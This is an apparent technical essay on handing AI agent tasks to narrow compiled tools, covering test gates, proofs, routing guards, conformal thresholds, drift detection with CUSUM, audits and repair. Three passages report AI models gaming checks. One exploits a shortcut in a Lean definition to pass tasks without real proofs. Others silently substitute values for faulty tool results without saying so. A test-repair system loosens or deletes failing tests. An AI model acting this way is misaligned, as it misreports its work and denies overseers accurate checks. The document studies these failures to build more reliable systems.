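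Even the tests written from the description missed three quarters of the faults, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to detect and mostly used small models. The tests ran 96 to 99 percent of the lines of code on average, but running a faulty line exposes the fault only if the test checks for the right answer. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the correct behaviour. The resulting tests still detected at most about 30 percent of the faults.

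Developers can improve a gate by having a model write the tests before it writes the tool, or in a separate conversation that doesn't include the code. They can also have a different model write the tests, although both models may misread an ambiguous request in the same way. For example, if a user asks for an alarm "next Friday", both may pick the wrong week.

Wrong tests can also damage a good tool. If a model keeps revising its program until every test passes, a test that expects the wrong answer will make it introduce a mistake. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) measures how often tests reject correct code as well as how often they catch bugs, and concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a person. A person with little time should check the expected answers, especially for unusual cases, before reading the code.

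### Outputs with no exact answer

A tool that writes summaries can't pass a test that requires particular words, so Jaber and Jaber had a language model judge whether each of the tool's summaries was equivalent to the agent's. To pass, 80 percent had to be equivalent. The tool passed with 20 tickets, scoring 85 percent, but failed with 40 tickets, scoring 42.5 percent. The counts suggest that 17 of the 40 summaries matched exactly and that the judge rejected the other 23. The score alone does not show whether those 23 were bad or the judge was too strict.

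*Noisy but Valid* (2026) deals with unreliable judges by measuring their errors on a small set of outputs that people have labelled. Suppose the judge accepts a share t of good outputs and a share f of bad ones. If a share q of the tool's outputs is good, the judge will accept a share m = tq + f(1 − q). Solving for q gives

q = (m − f) / (t − f).

If a judge accepts 95 percent of good summaries and 40 percent of bad ones, and it accepts 82 percent of the tool's summaries, then only about 76 percent of the tool's summaries are good. A gate that required 80 percent to be good, and used the judge's acceptance rate as that percentage, would wrongly accept the tool.

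The correction depends on accurate estimates of t and f. If the 40 percent came from 50 bad summaries, the true figure could plausibly be between 26 and 54 percent, which would put the share of good summaries between 68 and 81 percent. The required 80 percent falls within that range, so the gate should report an inconclusive result. More labelled examples would narrow the range, but they must contain the kinds of mistake that the tool makes, because a judge that reliably detects bad grammar may still miss an invented fact.

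A judge can also decline to answer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses labelled examples to set how confident a judge must be before it gives a verdict. A judge that falls below this threshold searches the web for evidence and tries again under a second threshold, then abstains if it falls short again. With high probability, this keeps the error rate among the verdicts it gives below a chosen limit. A gate could pass the abstentions to a person. Badshah and colleagues tested the method on factual questions, for which a search can find evidence. A search is less likely to show whether a summary left out the point that mattered most to the reader.

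### What a proof adds

A proof, unlike a test, covers every input that meets its stated conditions. A program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the specifications in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean.

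Models can now do this for real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reported that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

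Building a large program and its proofs together is harder. *Vero* (2026) found that the strongest agent could satisfy over 80 percent of individual specifications but could not keep a whole software project consistent. Most narrow tools are much smaller than a whole project.

Deciding what to prove about a narrow tool is the harder problem. Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean programming language, describes an AI that translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean and proved the translation correct. The theorem states that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file up to a size limit. No set of tests could guarantee this. But the theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

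In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method for writing formally checked programs in Dafny and tried it on simple coding tasks. The checker accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of those accepted made no formal claim about their result. For those, the checker had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would eventually stop. Vempaty and colleagues copied the earlier work's instructions, which did not call for such claims, so the result is better evidence of how little "verified" can mean than of what models can do.

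In their own system, every proof had to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5 percent of the proved programs on one benchmark and 14.8 percent on another failed hidden tests. Translation errors or faulty tests may explain some of the failures, but a weak specification can also cause such failures. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 has a valid proof.

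A model may also exploit such a gap. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which the Lean checker accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof because of a shortcut in a definition. Somebody therefore has to check the specification and its definitions against what the user wanted. This is far less work than reading the proof, because the specification is usually much shorter.

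A developer who already has a trusted program can use it as the specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) has agents write a faster version of a program and prove that it always gives the same result as the original. The new version keeps the old one's bugs but adds no new ones to its results. This helps when speeding up an existing narrow tool, but not with the first handback, because an agent's behaviour isn't a program that a proof can refer to.

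A proof also rests on assumptions about things outside the program. A proof that the alarm tool always leaves exactly one alarm switched on assumes that the phone's command for switching off an alarm works as documented. A software update could make that assumption false even if the tool's code stays the same.

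## How each request is sent to the tool or to the general system

Once a tool has passed its gate, a guard sends each new request to either the tool or the general system. The right choice depends on the resources each would use and the harm that mistakes would cause.

### The decision rule

For a given request, let e_t be the chance that the tool makes an error, e_g the chance that the general system does, and L the loss from an error. As before, a tool run costs r and an agent run costs a. The expected cost of using the tool is r + e_t L, and the expected cost of using the agent is a + e_g L. The tool is the better choice when the first sum is smaller, which means

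(e_t − e_g)L < a − r.

The left side is the expected loss from the tool's extra errors, and the right side is the saving per run. The cost of building the tool doesn't appear because the developer has already paid it.

In the AppWorld tests by García-Carrasco and colleagues, a workflow cost about $0.0026 less per run than the agent. If an error costs $1, that saving justifies at most one extra error in about 385 requests. The limit is about one in 4 if an error costs a cent, and about one in 38,500 if it costs $100.

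Differences this small are hard to measure. Even if the agent never made a mistake, the tool would need 1,151 runs without a failure to bring the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate below 0.26 percent. When agent runs are cheap and errors are expensive, saving money is therefore a poor reason to use a tool that might be less accurate. If the tool is more accurate than the agent, the left side is negative, and the tool is the better choice however much an error costs.

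The rule assumes that an error does the same harm whichever system makes it. But an agent that has a problem may report it, while a tool's silent error can go unnoticed for weeks. If the loss per error is L_t for the tool and L_g for the general system, the left side becomes e_t L_t − e_g L_g.

### The reject option and learning to defer

Chow studied a simpler version of this choice in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A pattern-recognition system can either classify a case or reject it. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the system should classify the case only when its answer has at least a 1 − c chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which sets the threshold at 80 percent. The system should then classify the case whether the chance is 88 or 96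 percent. A guard therefore only has to determine whether e_t is low enough, not its exact value.

Chow's rule is a special case of the decision rule, which can also be written as

e_t < e_g + (a − r)/L.

If the general system is equally reliable on every request and the costs don't change, the right side is a constant, equivalent to Chow's c. For example, if the general system is wrong 1 percent of the time and the saving is again worth 0.26 percentage points, the tool should act only when it has more than a 98.74 percent chance of being right.

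Such a precise threshold is useful only if the estimated chances are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when these estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For instance, if a tool's estimated accuracy is too high for requests to delete an alarm, those requests could have a stricter threshold.

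A fallback's reliability also usually varies from request to request. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) called the more general problem "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. They imagine a skin cancer detector that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

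*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that the best possible rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. The paper also allows for an extra penalty for asking the expert, and setting that penalty to (a − r)/L gives the decision rule above. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out that an expert can outperform even the best classifier by having information the classifier lacks. An agent may have this advantage over a tool because it can open the calendar or ask the user a question.

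Mozannar and Sontag also show why it can help to design the tool and the guard together. In their example, the cases come from two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. A simple classifier trained on all the cases does badly on both groups. If the expert handles the larger group, the same kind of classifier can be fitted to the smaller one and do well. Similarly, a developer who first decides which requests a tool will keep may be able to build a simpler and more accurate tool.

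### What a guard can check

Nobody knows e_t for an individual request, so a guard has to rely on signs that the tool is likely to be right. It can check the input's form, the input's similarity to past requests, the tool's confidence, or the state of the environment.

An input schema specifies what the tool accepts. The alarm tool's schema might require a number of minutes, a direction and a name that matches exactly one alarm. If two alarms have the same name, the request goes to the agent. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar contracts for parts of vehicles and drones. Each contract states the conditions a component needs, such as a certain sensor quality, and the component outputs "unknown" when they do not hold. Schema checks are exact and take little compute, but they can't catch a plausible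 mistake. If a model misreads "half an hour later" as "half an hour earlier", the result still fits the schema.

A similarity-based guard compares each request with earlier ones. El Yadouni and Li send a request to a compiled workflow only if the similarity exceeds a conservative threshold. They did not measure how often this picks the right workflow, a serious gap because one of their workflows handles money.

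One simple way to measure the similarity of two requests is to break each into overlapping runs of three characters, called trigrams, and divide the number of trigrams they share by the number that appear in either. "Cancel my alarm" and "don't cancel my alarm" have opposite meanings but share 13 of 19 trigrams, a similarity of 68 percent. "Cancel my alarm" shares no trigrams with "turn off tomorrow's wake-up", which may mean the same thing.

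Jaber and Jaber also use guards that compare trigrams, and they tested two of them on five familiar and five unfamiliar requests each. The guard for routing requests made no mistakes. The guard for sorting support tickets let in two or three of the five unfamiliar requests, depending on the similarity formula. Five requests are too few to show that even the better guard is reliable, because a guard that let in 45 percent of unfamiliar requests would still have a 5 percent chance of stopping all five.

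If the tool is a small model, a guard can use the probability the model assigns to its answer. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) compares other signals, such as asking a model to rate its own answer, checking whether repeated answers agree in meaning, and reading the model's internal activity. Ratings and repeated answers require the model to generate extra text, and the results depend on the wording of the prompt. Confidence is least trustworthy on unfamiliar requests, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Ordinary code usually produces no confidence score, but a developer can write it to return no answer in certain cases.

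None of these guards would detect that the phone had started storing alarm times in a different time zone. This week's request might still match last week's word for word. An environment check could catch the change by first reading an alarm whose time is known. PreAct's screen checks are environment checks.

### Conformal calibration

A guard that scores requests needs a threshold, and conformal calibration is a way to choose one from past data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version for detecting unusual inputs. Applied to a guard, it has five steps:

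1. Choose a score that is higher for stranger requests, such as 1 minus the similarity to the closest request used to build the tool.
2. Collect n familiar requests that played no part in building the tool or the score, and score each one.
3. Choose α, the largest share of familiar requests that the guard may turn away.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
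5. Send a new request to the tool if its score is no higher than the threshold, and otherwise to the general system.

With 99 past requests and α at 10 percent, the threshold is the 90th score. A new familiar request's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the guard turns the request away only if its score lands in the last ten. With nine past requests and α at 5 percent, the threshold would be the tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the guard would have to let everything in.

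The limit applies only to familiar requests and doesn't restrict how many novel ones get in. Even if the scores were random numbers, the guard would turn away about 10 percent of familiar requests, as intended, but would also let in about 90 percent of novel ones. A better score could stop nearly all novel requests with the same α. To find out how many get in, a developer has to test the guard on requests known to be novel. Jaber and Jaber describe α as setting a price on answers beyond the recorded inputs, but α neither measures nor limits the errors in those answers.

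Raising α lowers a guard's threshold, which makes the guard stricter but allows more unnecessary fallbacks. Under the decision rule, this is worthwhile when errors do a lot of harm compared with the cost of running the agent.

The limit on unnecessary fallbacks holds only if new familiar requests come from the same mix as the past ones, so drift can break it. The limit is also an average over all users, so the 10 percent turned away might all be people who write in a particular dialect. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest calibrating separately for each group. The limit also averages over all the sets of past requests the developer might have collected, and one set may give a worse threshold than another. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) offers a stronger guarantee for the set actually used, though the guard may then detect fewer novel requests.

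Past requests may include some that don't belong. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that, in realistic cases, these don't push unnecessary fallbacks above the limit, but they make the guard worse at detecting novel requests. It proposes having people label the most suspicious items and removing those found not to belong.

Using several guards catches more kinds of problem but also causes more unnecessary fallbacks. If four independent guards each turn away 5 percent of familiar requests, together they turn away 19 percent. A developer who wants to turn away at most 10 percent in total can set each guard to turn away 2.5 percent.

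### A stream of 300 support tickets

Jaber and Jaber tested conformally calibrated guards on their stream of 300 support tickets, which contained 56 distinct texts. New categories of ticket appeared at three scheduled points. The system started without a tool. Whenever the guard rejected a ticket, a general system answered it and the answer was added to the record. After every eight new distinct tickets in the record, the compiler tried to build a better tool, which replaced the old one if it passed the gate.

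In the cheapest of three runs, the fallback was the original agent, which cost $59 per million tickets. The compiler built the first tool after eight tickets, so the average cost over the first part of the stream fell to $18.90 per million. The first two changes in the stream brought tickets that the guard rejected. Costs rose briefly, and the compiler built a second and then a third tool from the agent's answers.

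The third change added fraud tickets worded much like the earlier billing tickets. The guard accepted most of them, so fewer than eight new texts reached the agent and the compiler never built a fourth tool. Costs still settled at $2.30 to $2.50 per million, or about one fallback in every 25 tickets. The cost curve therefore looked equally good whether a new tool had learned to handle the new tickets or the guard had failed to detect them.

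The whole run cost $0.0028, compared with an estimated $0.0177 for using the agent on every ticket. In the other two runs, the fallback was a general model without the agent's own instructions.

| Guard and fallback | α | Answered by tools | Tool answers that differed from the intended labels | New tools | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose guard, general model | 0.10 | 272 | 48.9% | 1 accepted | $0.0078 |
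| Strict guard, general model | 0.40 | 194 | 28.4% | 1 accepted, 3 rejected | $0.0334 |
| Strict guard, original agent | 0.40 | 253 | 53.8% | 3 accepted | $0.0028 |

With the loose guard, the tool answered 272 of the 300 tickets at almost no cost, but 133 of its answers were wrong without any warning. In 32 cases it labelled a security problem as an ordinary bug. An α of 10 percent limited how many familiar tickets the guard turned away, but the errors came mostly from new tickets that it let in.

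Making the guard stricter reduced both the tool's total answers and its wrong answers by 78. The stricter guard therefore seems to have removed errors without losing correct answers, probably because most familiar tickets were exact repeats and easy to recognise. The extra fallbacks cost $0.0256, or about $0.0003 per error removed. If the general model labelled those tickets correctly, the stricter guard was worth using unless an error cost less than that.

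The strict guard still made the system expensive when the fallback was the general model. That model used labels the contract did not allow, so the gate rejected three new tools trained on its answers. Without a better tool, new tickets kept going to the general model, and the run cost nearly twice as much as using the original agent for every ticket would have.

Using the original agent as the fallback solved this problem, but the tools still missed the same labels as the agent. By the decision rule, the tools may have been the right choice anyway, since falling back to an agent that makes the same mistake costs more and corrects nothing. On requests the guard rejects, the system can't be more accurate than its fallback.

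### Routers and cascades

Routers and cascades involve a similar choice between models. FrugalGPT, from 2023, is an early cascade that tries models from small to large. RouteLLM, from 2024, trains a router on preference data, which records which of two answers people prefer. A cascade incurs the small model's cost on every request, including those it escalates. If the small model costs r per request, the large model costs a, and the small model answers a share k of requests, the average cost is r + (1 − k)a. This is lower than a only if k is greater than r/a. A small model that costs a tenth as much as the large one therefore has to answer more than a tenth of the requests to lower the average cost.

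*Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a method close to frontier retreat. Its cascade runs from a simple statistical classifier through a small neural network to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The large model answers everything at first, and the smaller models learn from its answers until they can handle most requests. On four tasks, including sorting film reviews and checking facts, this cut costs by up to 90 percent with accuracy comparable to the large model's.

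The method checks a small model's confidence only on requests that reach the large model, so when a small model is confidently wrong, its answer goes out uncorrected. Nie and colleagues send some requests straight to the large model at random, which can expose such errors, but they reduce the share over time. Keeping a small random share would make later problems easier to notice.

More recent evaluations find that routers add only modest gains. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models. Several, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did not reliably beat using the single best model for everything. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports the following averages from that benchmark for routers that aimed only at accuracy.

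| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.79 |
| Best single model for everything | 68.01 |
| Best router | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.10 |
| A model that gets each question right, if there is one | 91.64 |

The best router came close to the score for choosing one model per dataset, which suggests that routers mainly learn to recognise broad kinds of question. They are much worse at predicting which individual questions a model will get wrong. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points, and the best results were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the score for choosing the best model for every question. Simply looking up the most similar past questions came second on average. Increasing the training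 data to 300,000 questions, along with other improvements, added an average of 1.24 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that a router may need to see part of a model's attempt before it can do much better.

These results are less discouraging for a handback than they look, because a guard mostly has to recognise a kind of request, and even simple routers can do that. It will probably be worse at finding the unusual alarm request that the tool would get wrong, so a developer who knows of a difficult case should write an explicit check for it.

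Unfamiliar questions are a bigger concern. A router in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) chose the right model 78.7 percent of the time on questions like those in its training data, but only 39.2 percent of the time on medical questions. It sent 621 questions that needed a larger model to a small one, and made the opposite mistake once. The small model had been the right choice for 79.3 percent of the training questions, so a router could score well by nearly always choosing it. This router also relied heavily on a question's length rather than its difficulty.

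Some routers cope better with changes in the kind of question they receive. *LLM Router* (2026) describes one that uses a model's internal activity while the model reads the question. It lost only 0.74 points on the humanities and social sciences after training on science questions, but 11.43 when its training data left out an entire benchmark of very hard questions. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers seldom test routers under such changes. It also warns that the two kinds of routing error are not equally harmful, and that overall accuracy hides the difference. A guard trained on a log in which the tool was nearly always right could learn the same bias towards the tool, so its training should penalise a wrong handback more heavily than an unnecessary fallback.

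### Simplex and the safety boundary

Control engineers have long paired a capable system with a simpler one, but for a different reason. In the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, a capable controller normally runs the machine, though nobody can fully verify it. A simple, verified controller takes over when the capable one is about to make the machine unsafe.

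Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with two programs that sort a list, a fast unverified one and a slow verified one. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any. It then checks that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the list is out of order or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it instead, so the final list is always correct, whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

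An aircraft's monitor has to predict whether the next command is safe, because checking the result afterward would be too late. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The monitor switches to that controller before the machine leaves this set, allowing for how far it could move in one time step. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example that no controller could stop a car in time if it were two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, even though it has not crashed yet.

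They also describe a real rescue by a related system. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a sharp turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up. In this case, the human pilot was the capable but unverified controller. Zheng and colleagues propose having a verified controller ready to take over in the same way in vehicles and drones that use large AI models.

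Simplex resembles frontier retreat because a simple system takes over from a capable one, but Simplex responds to danger rather than to the stability of the task. Its monitor switches when the machine nears the edge of the states it can recover from, even if the situation has never come up before. A handback guard uses a tool because the request belongs to a stable task, even if nothing is at risk. A task's stability doesn't determine its risk, since mistakes can be serious in a stable task like paying monthly salaries and hardly matter in turning a shopping list into a limerick, which may be a new task.

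In unclear cases, a handback guard should also do the reverse of a Simplex monitor and select the general system. The Simplex monitor should select the simple controller because engineers have verified that it can keep the machine safe from any recoverable state. A narrow tool has to finish the user's task, whereas the F-16's automatic system only had to prevent a crash and did not have to complete the training flight.

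A system can use both methods. A small verified program could block any payment over a set limit, whether a tool or an agent proposed it. As Hobbs and colleagues point out for aircraft, such a safeguard does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers don't have to verify the safeguard again when the controller changes.

A recoverable state is also useful when a guard stops a tool halfway through a task. If the alarm tool switches off the old alarms before setting the new one, a failure between the two steps could leave the user with no alarm. If it sets the new alarm first, the worst result is an extra alarm, and the agent can still finish the job.

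## How a task is taken back when conditions change

A fallback can mean that one request was unusual or that the tool no longer works. If somebody asks for an alarm that rings only when it rains, the general system can handle that request and the alarm tool can keep handling the rest. If a software update changes how the phone stores times, the tool will get every later request wrong, so the whole task has to go back to the general system.

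A single fallback doesn't show which of these has happened, but a cluster can. Suppose a guard normally rejects 5 percent of requests. It would reject ten or more of the next 50 by chance less than once in a thousand times, so that many fallbacks would be a strong sign of drift. This sign won't appear if the guard accepts the changed requests, as Jaber and Jaber's guard did with most of the fraud tickets.

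Drift can start in three places:

- The inputs can change. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give the example of a model that recognises vehicles in images and may become unreliable when new types of vehicle appear.
- The right answer can change while the inputs stay the same. If a shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, a tool that used to be right to accept a 20-day-old jacket is now wrong.
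- The environment can change. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, list eight ways this happens to software, including a web address that moves, a data format that gains a field and a service that adopts a new login method.

A guard that measures similarity may detect new inputs, and an environment check may detect a moved address. Neither can detect the shop's new policy, because the request and the software look the same as before. Somebody has to report that kind of drift or find it by comparing the tool's answers with correct ones.

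### A firmware update at Microsoft

Malik describes a case of environmental drift in Microsoft's network-operations system. A firmware update changed the format of a command's output, which broke a deterministic playbook's parser, the code that extracts values from text. The system moved the playbook back to its hybrid form so that a model could read the output, then promoted it back to deterministic code after a series of clean runs.

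The system automatically demotes a playbook if a run fails or violates a safety rule, or if the playbook stops passing its tests. Demotion to the hybrid form limits token use, because a hybrid run uses about a tenth as many tokens as a full agent run.

This failure was easy to detect because the parser stopped working. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, such as packets sent and packets lost, the parser might have kept running and returned the wrong values. The playbook's tests might also have missed the swap, because Malik's system generates them from earlier traces, and a test that replays the old output will still pass after the real output has changed.

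### Errors that raise no alarm

Silent errors can last for weeks. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) follows up an earlier study of 22 silent failures in one AI agent system in daily use. People found about 70 percent of them by reading the output as a user would, while more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing during most of the incidents. In one case, the system received an error page and turned it into an analysis of a "platform crisis".

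Wu built a program to detect this kind of plausible but false output, which had gone unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The program recognised all six examples of known failures but none of four new kinds. Wu also classified 24 incidents, 16 of which had left nothing in the output for such a program to find. These figures come from one system, studied by its own operator, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The problem with new kinds of failure is more general, because developers usually write a check after seeing the failure it is meant to catch.

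An agent can also hide a broken tool by correcting its results. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, a 2026 paper on detecting agent behaviour, describes tests in which a calculator sometimes gave models faulty results. In 10 to 85 percent of the faulty cases, depending on the model, the model substituted another value without rerunning the calculation or mentioning a problem. The user may still get the right answer, but nobody learns that the tool needs repair unless the log shows that the agent's value differs from the tool's result.

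Another approach is to monitor the environment for changes before they cause an error. *SoK*, a February 2026 survey of agent skills (stored procedures that agents can reuse), described such monitoring as "largely absent". Fan and colleagues have since built a monitor that identifies the details a skill depends on and checks only those. For example, it checks a version number in an installation command but ignores the same number in a comment. Checks that ignored this distinction raised false alarms in 40 percent of cases, while the monitor raised none in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed.

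The monitor was less good at finding every problem. Of 49 real skills, 22 had drifted, and it flagged 12 of them. It also flagged two others that the researchers had labelled unchanged but later judged to have drifted. The monitor works best on details a program can look up, such as web addresses and version numbers, and can miss a change that shows only when the skill runs.

### Auditing the tool

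In an audit, the general system repeats a random sample of the requests the tool has handled, and a program counts how often their answers differ. This can reveal errors the guard let through, whatever their cause. The general system should work out its answer without seeing the tool's, and it must not send a second email or make a second payment. An outbox like Cordon's can hold back its emails.

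Suppose a tool handles 1,000 requests a day and each has a 2 percent chance of being audited. That gives an average of 20 audits a day. Assume for now that the general system is always right. If the tool is wrong 1 percent of the time, the audits find an average of 0.2 errors a day. If drift raises the error rate to 10 percent, they find an average of 2.

A simple rule is to raise an alarm when an audit finds three or more disagreements in a day. If the daily average is m, the chance of an alarm on any given day is approximately

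P = 1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2).

With m at 2, the chance is 32.3 percent, so the alarm takes an average of 1/0.323, or about 3.1 days. At 100 wrong answers a day, the tool gives about 310 before the alarm. With m at 0.2, the chance is 0.115 percent, so a false alarm occurs about once in 870 days.

Detection can take much longer than average. There is a 6.5 percent chance of no alarm in the first week, by which time the tool will have given about 700 wrong answers. Smaller changes are harder to detect, so under this rule they can cause more wrong answers than large ones. If the error rate rises to only 3 percent, the alarm takes about 43 days, and the tool gives roughly 1,300 wrong answers first.

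The rule is slow because it ignores what happened on previous days. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. Franck and colleagues trace the method to a 1954 paper by Page and give the formula

Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − μ₀ − K),

where U starts at 0. Here Xₜ is the number of disagreements on day t, μ₀ is the normal daily average, and K is half the smallest increase that the developer wants to detect quickly. The alarm sounds when U exceeds a limit H. Raising H makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

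The Page-Hinkley test, common in work on drift, is mathematically equivalent. It keeps a running total of Xₜ − μ₀ − K and raises an alarm when the total is more than H above its lowest point so far. The two often differ in how they set the baseline, μ₀. Quality-control engineers usually use a target or an average from a trial period, while researchers on drift often use the average of all observations so far. The second method needs no trial period, but errors after a change raise the baseline and make the change harder to detect.

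In the example, a developer who wants to detect a rise to a 4 percent error rate would set μ₀ at 0.2 and K at 0.3. Each day, U changes by the number of disagreements minus 0.5. With H at 3, five days with 2, 0, 2, 1 and 1 disagreements would take U to 1.5, 1, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 and set off the alarm. The simpler rule would have missed this, because no single day had three disagreements.

| Tool's error rate | Three disagreements in a day | CUSUM with H = 3 |
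|---|---|---|
| Rises to 10% | 3.1 days, 310 wrong answers | 3.0 days, 300 wrong answers |
| Rises to 3% | 43 days, 1,300 wrong answers | 20 days, 610 wrong answers |
| Stays at 1% | False alarm every 870 days | False alarm every 1,460 days |

CUSUM detects the large change about as fast as the other method and the small one in half the time, with fewer false alarms. Both methods use the same 20 audits, which cost only 2 percent as much as running the agent on every request.

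Real general systems make mistakes and vary their wording, which adds disagreements that have nothing to do with drift. If the two systems normally disagreed on 5 percent of requests, the simple rule would raise a false alarm about every 12 days. A developer should first measure the normal rate of disagreement and ignore harmless differences such as capitalization. An audit will also miss any mistake that both systems make. If nobody has told the agent about the shop's new return period, it will accept the old jacket too.

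Random audits don't help much with rare tasks. If 2 percent of runs are audited, a tool that runs once a week would get about one audit a year, so it is better to check every result, for instance by reading the phone's alarm list after each run.

When correct answers arrive late or not at all, a program can monitor the inputs or the tool's outputs instead. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that this assumes a change in either may mean worse performance. A sudden rise in tickets labelled "billing" could mean that the tool is mislabelling them, or that the company has raised its prices. The shop's new return policy might not change the inputs or the outputs.

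### Patching, recompiling or retiring the tool

After an alarm, the safest first step is usually to send all requests for the task to the general system. If a CUSUM raised the alarm, the last day U was zero roughly dates the start of the problem, so somebody can recheck the results since then. The developer can then patch the tool, compile a new one from fresh traces, or retire it.

A patch is easiest when the developer knows exactly what changed. Fan and colleagues had a model repair outdated skills in one attempt. It succeeded 10 percent of the time when told only that the skill was out of date, and 78 percent of the time when told which assumption had failed and where it appeared in the skill. Success meant that the new value had replaced the old one in the text, which does not prove that the skill worked. Replacing a value was easier than changing a procedure, and the model failed on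 all three changes to a login method.

Programs that operate graphical interfaces can go through a longer cycle of repair. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), two model-based judges examine each run. One inspects the final state of the computer, and the other looks for the first step that went wrong. If a run fails, an agent continues from that point, and a coding model uses what the agent did to revise the program. The cycle was tested on 356 cases where an agent had failed at a task three times, and in 62 of them it produced a program that succeeded in three out of three runs.

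The judges were too strict. They rejected 69 to 94 percent of unreliable programs but accepted only 11 to 40 percent of reliable ones, which led to unnecessary revisions. Learning a program took 33 to 49 minutes on average, depending on the benchmark and model, so a user would wait about that long if a change required starting again.

These repairs took place before the programs went into use. Once the programs are in use, a model checks the screen before each action that would change something. If it blocks the action, the system can call an agent, repeat the learning cycle or ask a person. Suh and colleagues tested the check by starting working programs from unexpected states, which led to 24 actions that the check should have blocked. One model missed 17 of them and another missed 6. The more cautious model also interrupted 9.4 to 25 percent of correct runs, while the other interrupted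 at most 8.4 percent.

Zhong and colleagues' system repairs its map of a website. If a click fails because a button has changed, a model inspects the page, corrects the step and saves the correction for later tasks. Other repairs add a pause while a page loads or a note about how a form behaves. Zhong and colleagues made these repairs during a preparation phase and turned repair off for the main test, so their high success rate is weak evidence of how well it would handle months of changes to a live site.

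Automatic repair can also weaken the tests. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied a system that wrote and repaired tests for a business application. It appeared to repair seven of ten groups of tests. But in one of the seven, it had replaced a check that a value was 5 with a check that accepted almost any value, and in another it had deleted the failing test. Counting those two as failures, the success rate was 50 percent. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to what a test requires.

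Some tests need to change. After the shop shortens its return period, the outdated tool will still pass the old tests, and a correct replacement will fail them. Somebody who knows the new policy has to update the expected answers before a model repairs the code.

Recompiling can be cheap. García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled each of their workflows in three to five minutes for $0.041 to $0.070, not counting the traces. When they compiled each one twice more from the same traces, all six new versions passed their ten test cases, but the structures differed. The artists workflow had 20 steps the first time, then 15 and 19. A reviewer may therefore have to read the whole recompiled tool, even if only one detail of the task has changed.

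None of these tests involved drift. After a real change, the compiler needs traces from the new conditions, because old traces could lead it to recreate the outdated procedure. If it needs three new traces, a weekly task will stay with the agent for three weeks. A patch avoids this wait if the cause is clear.

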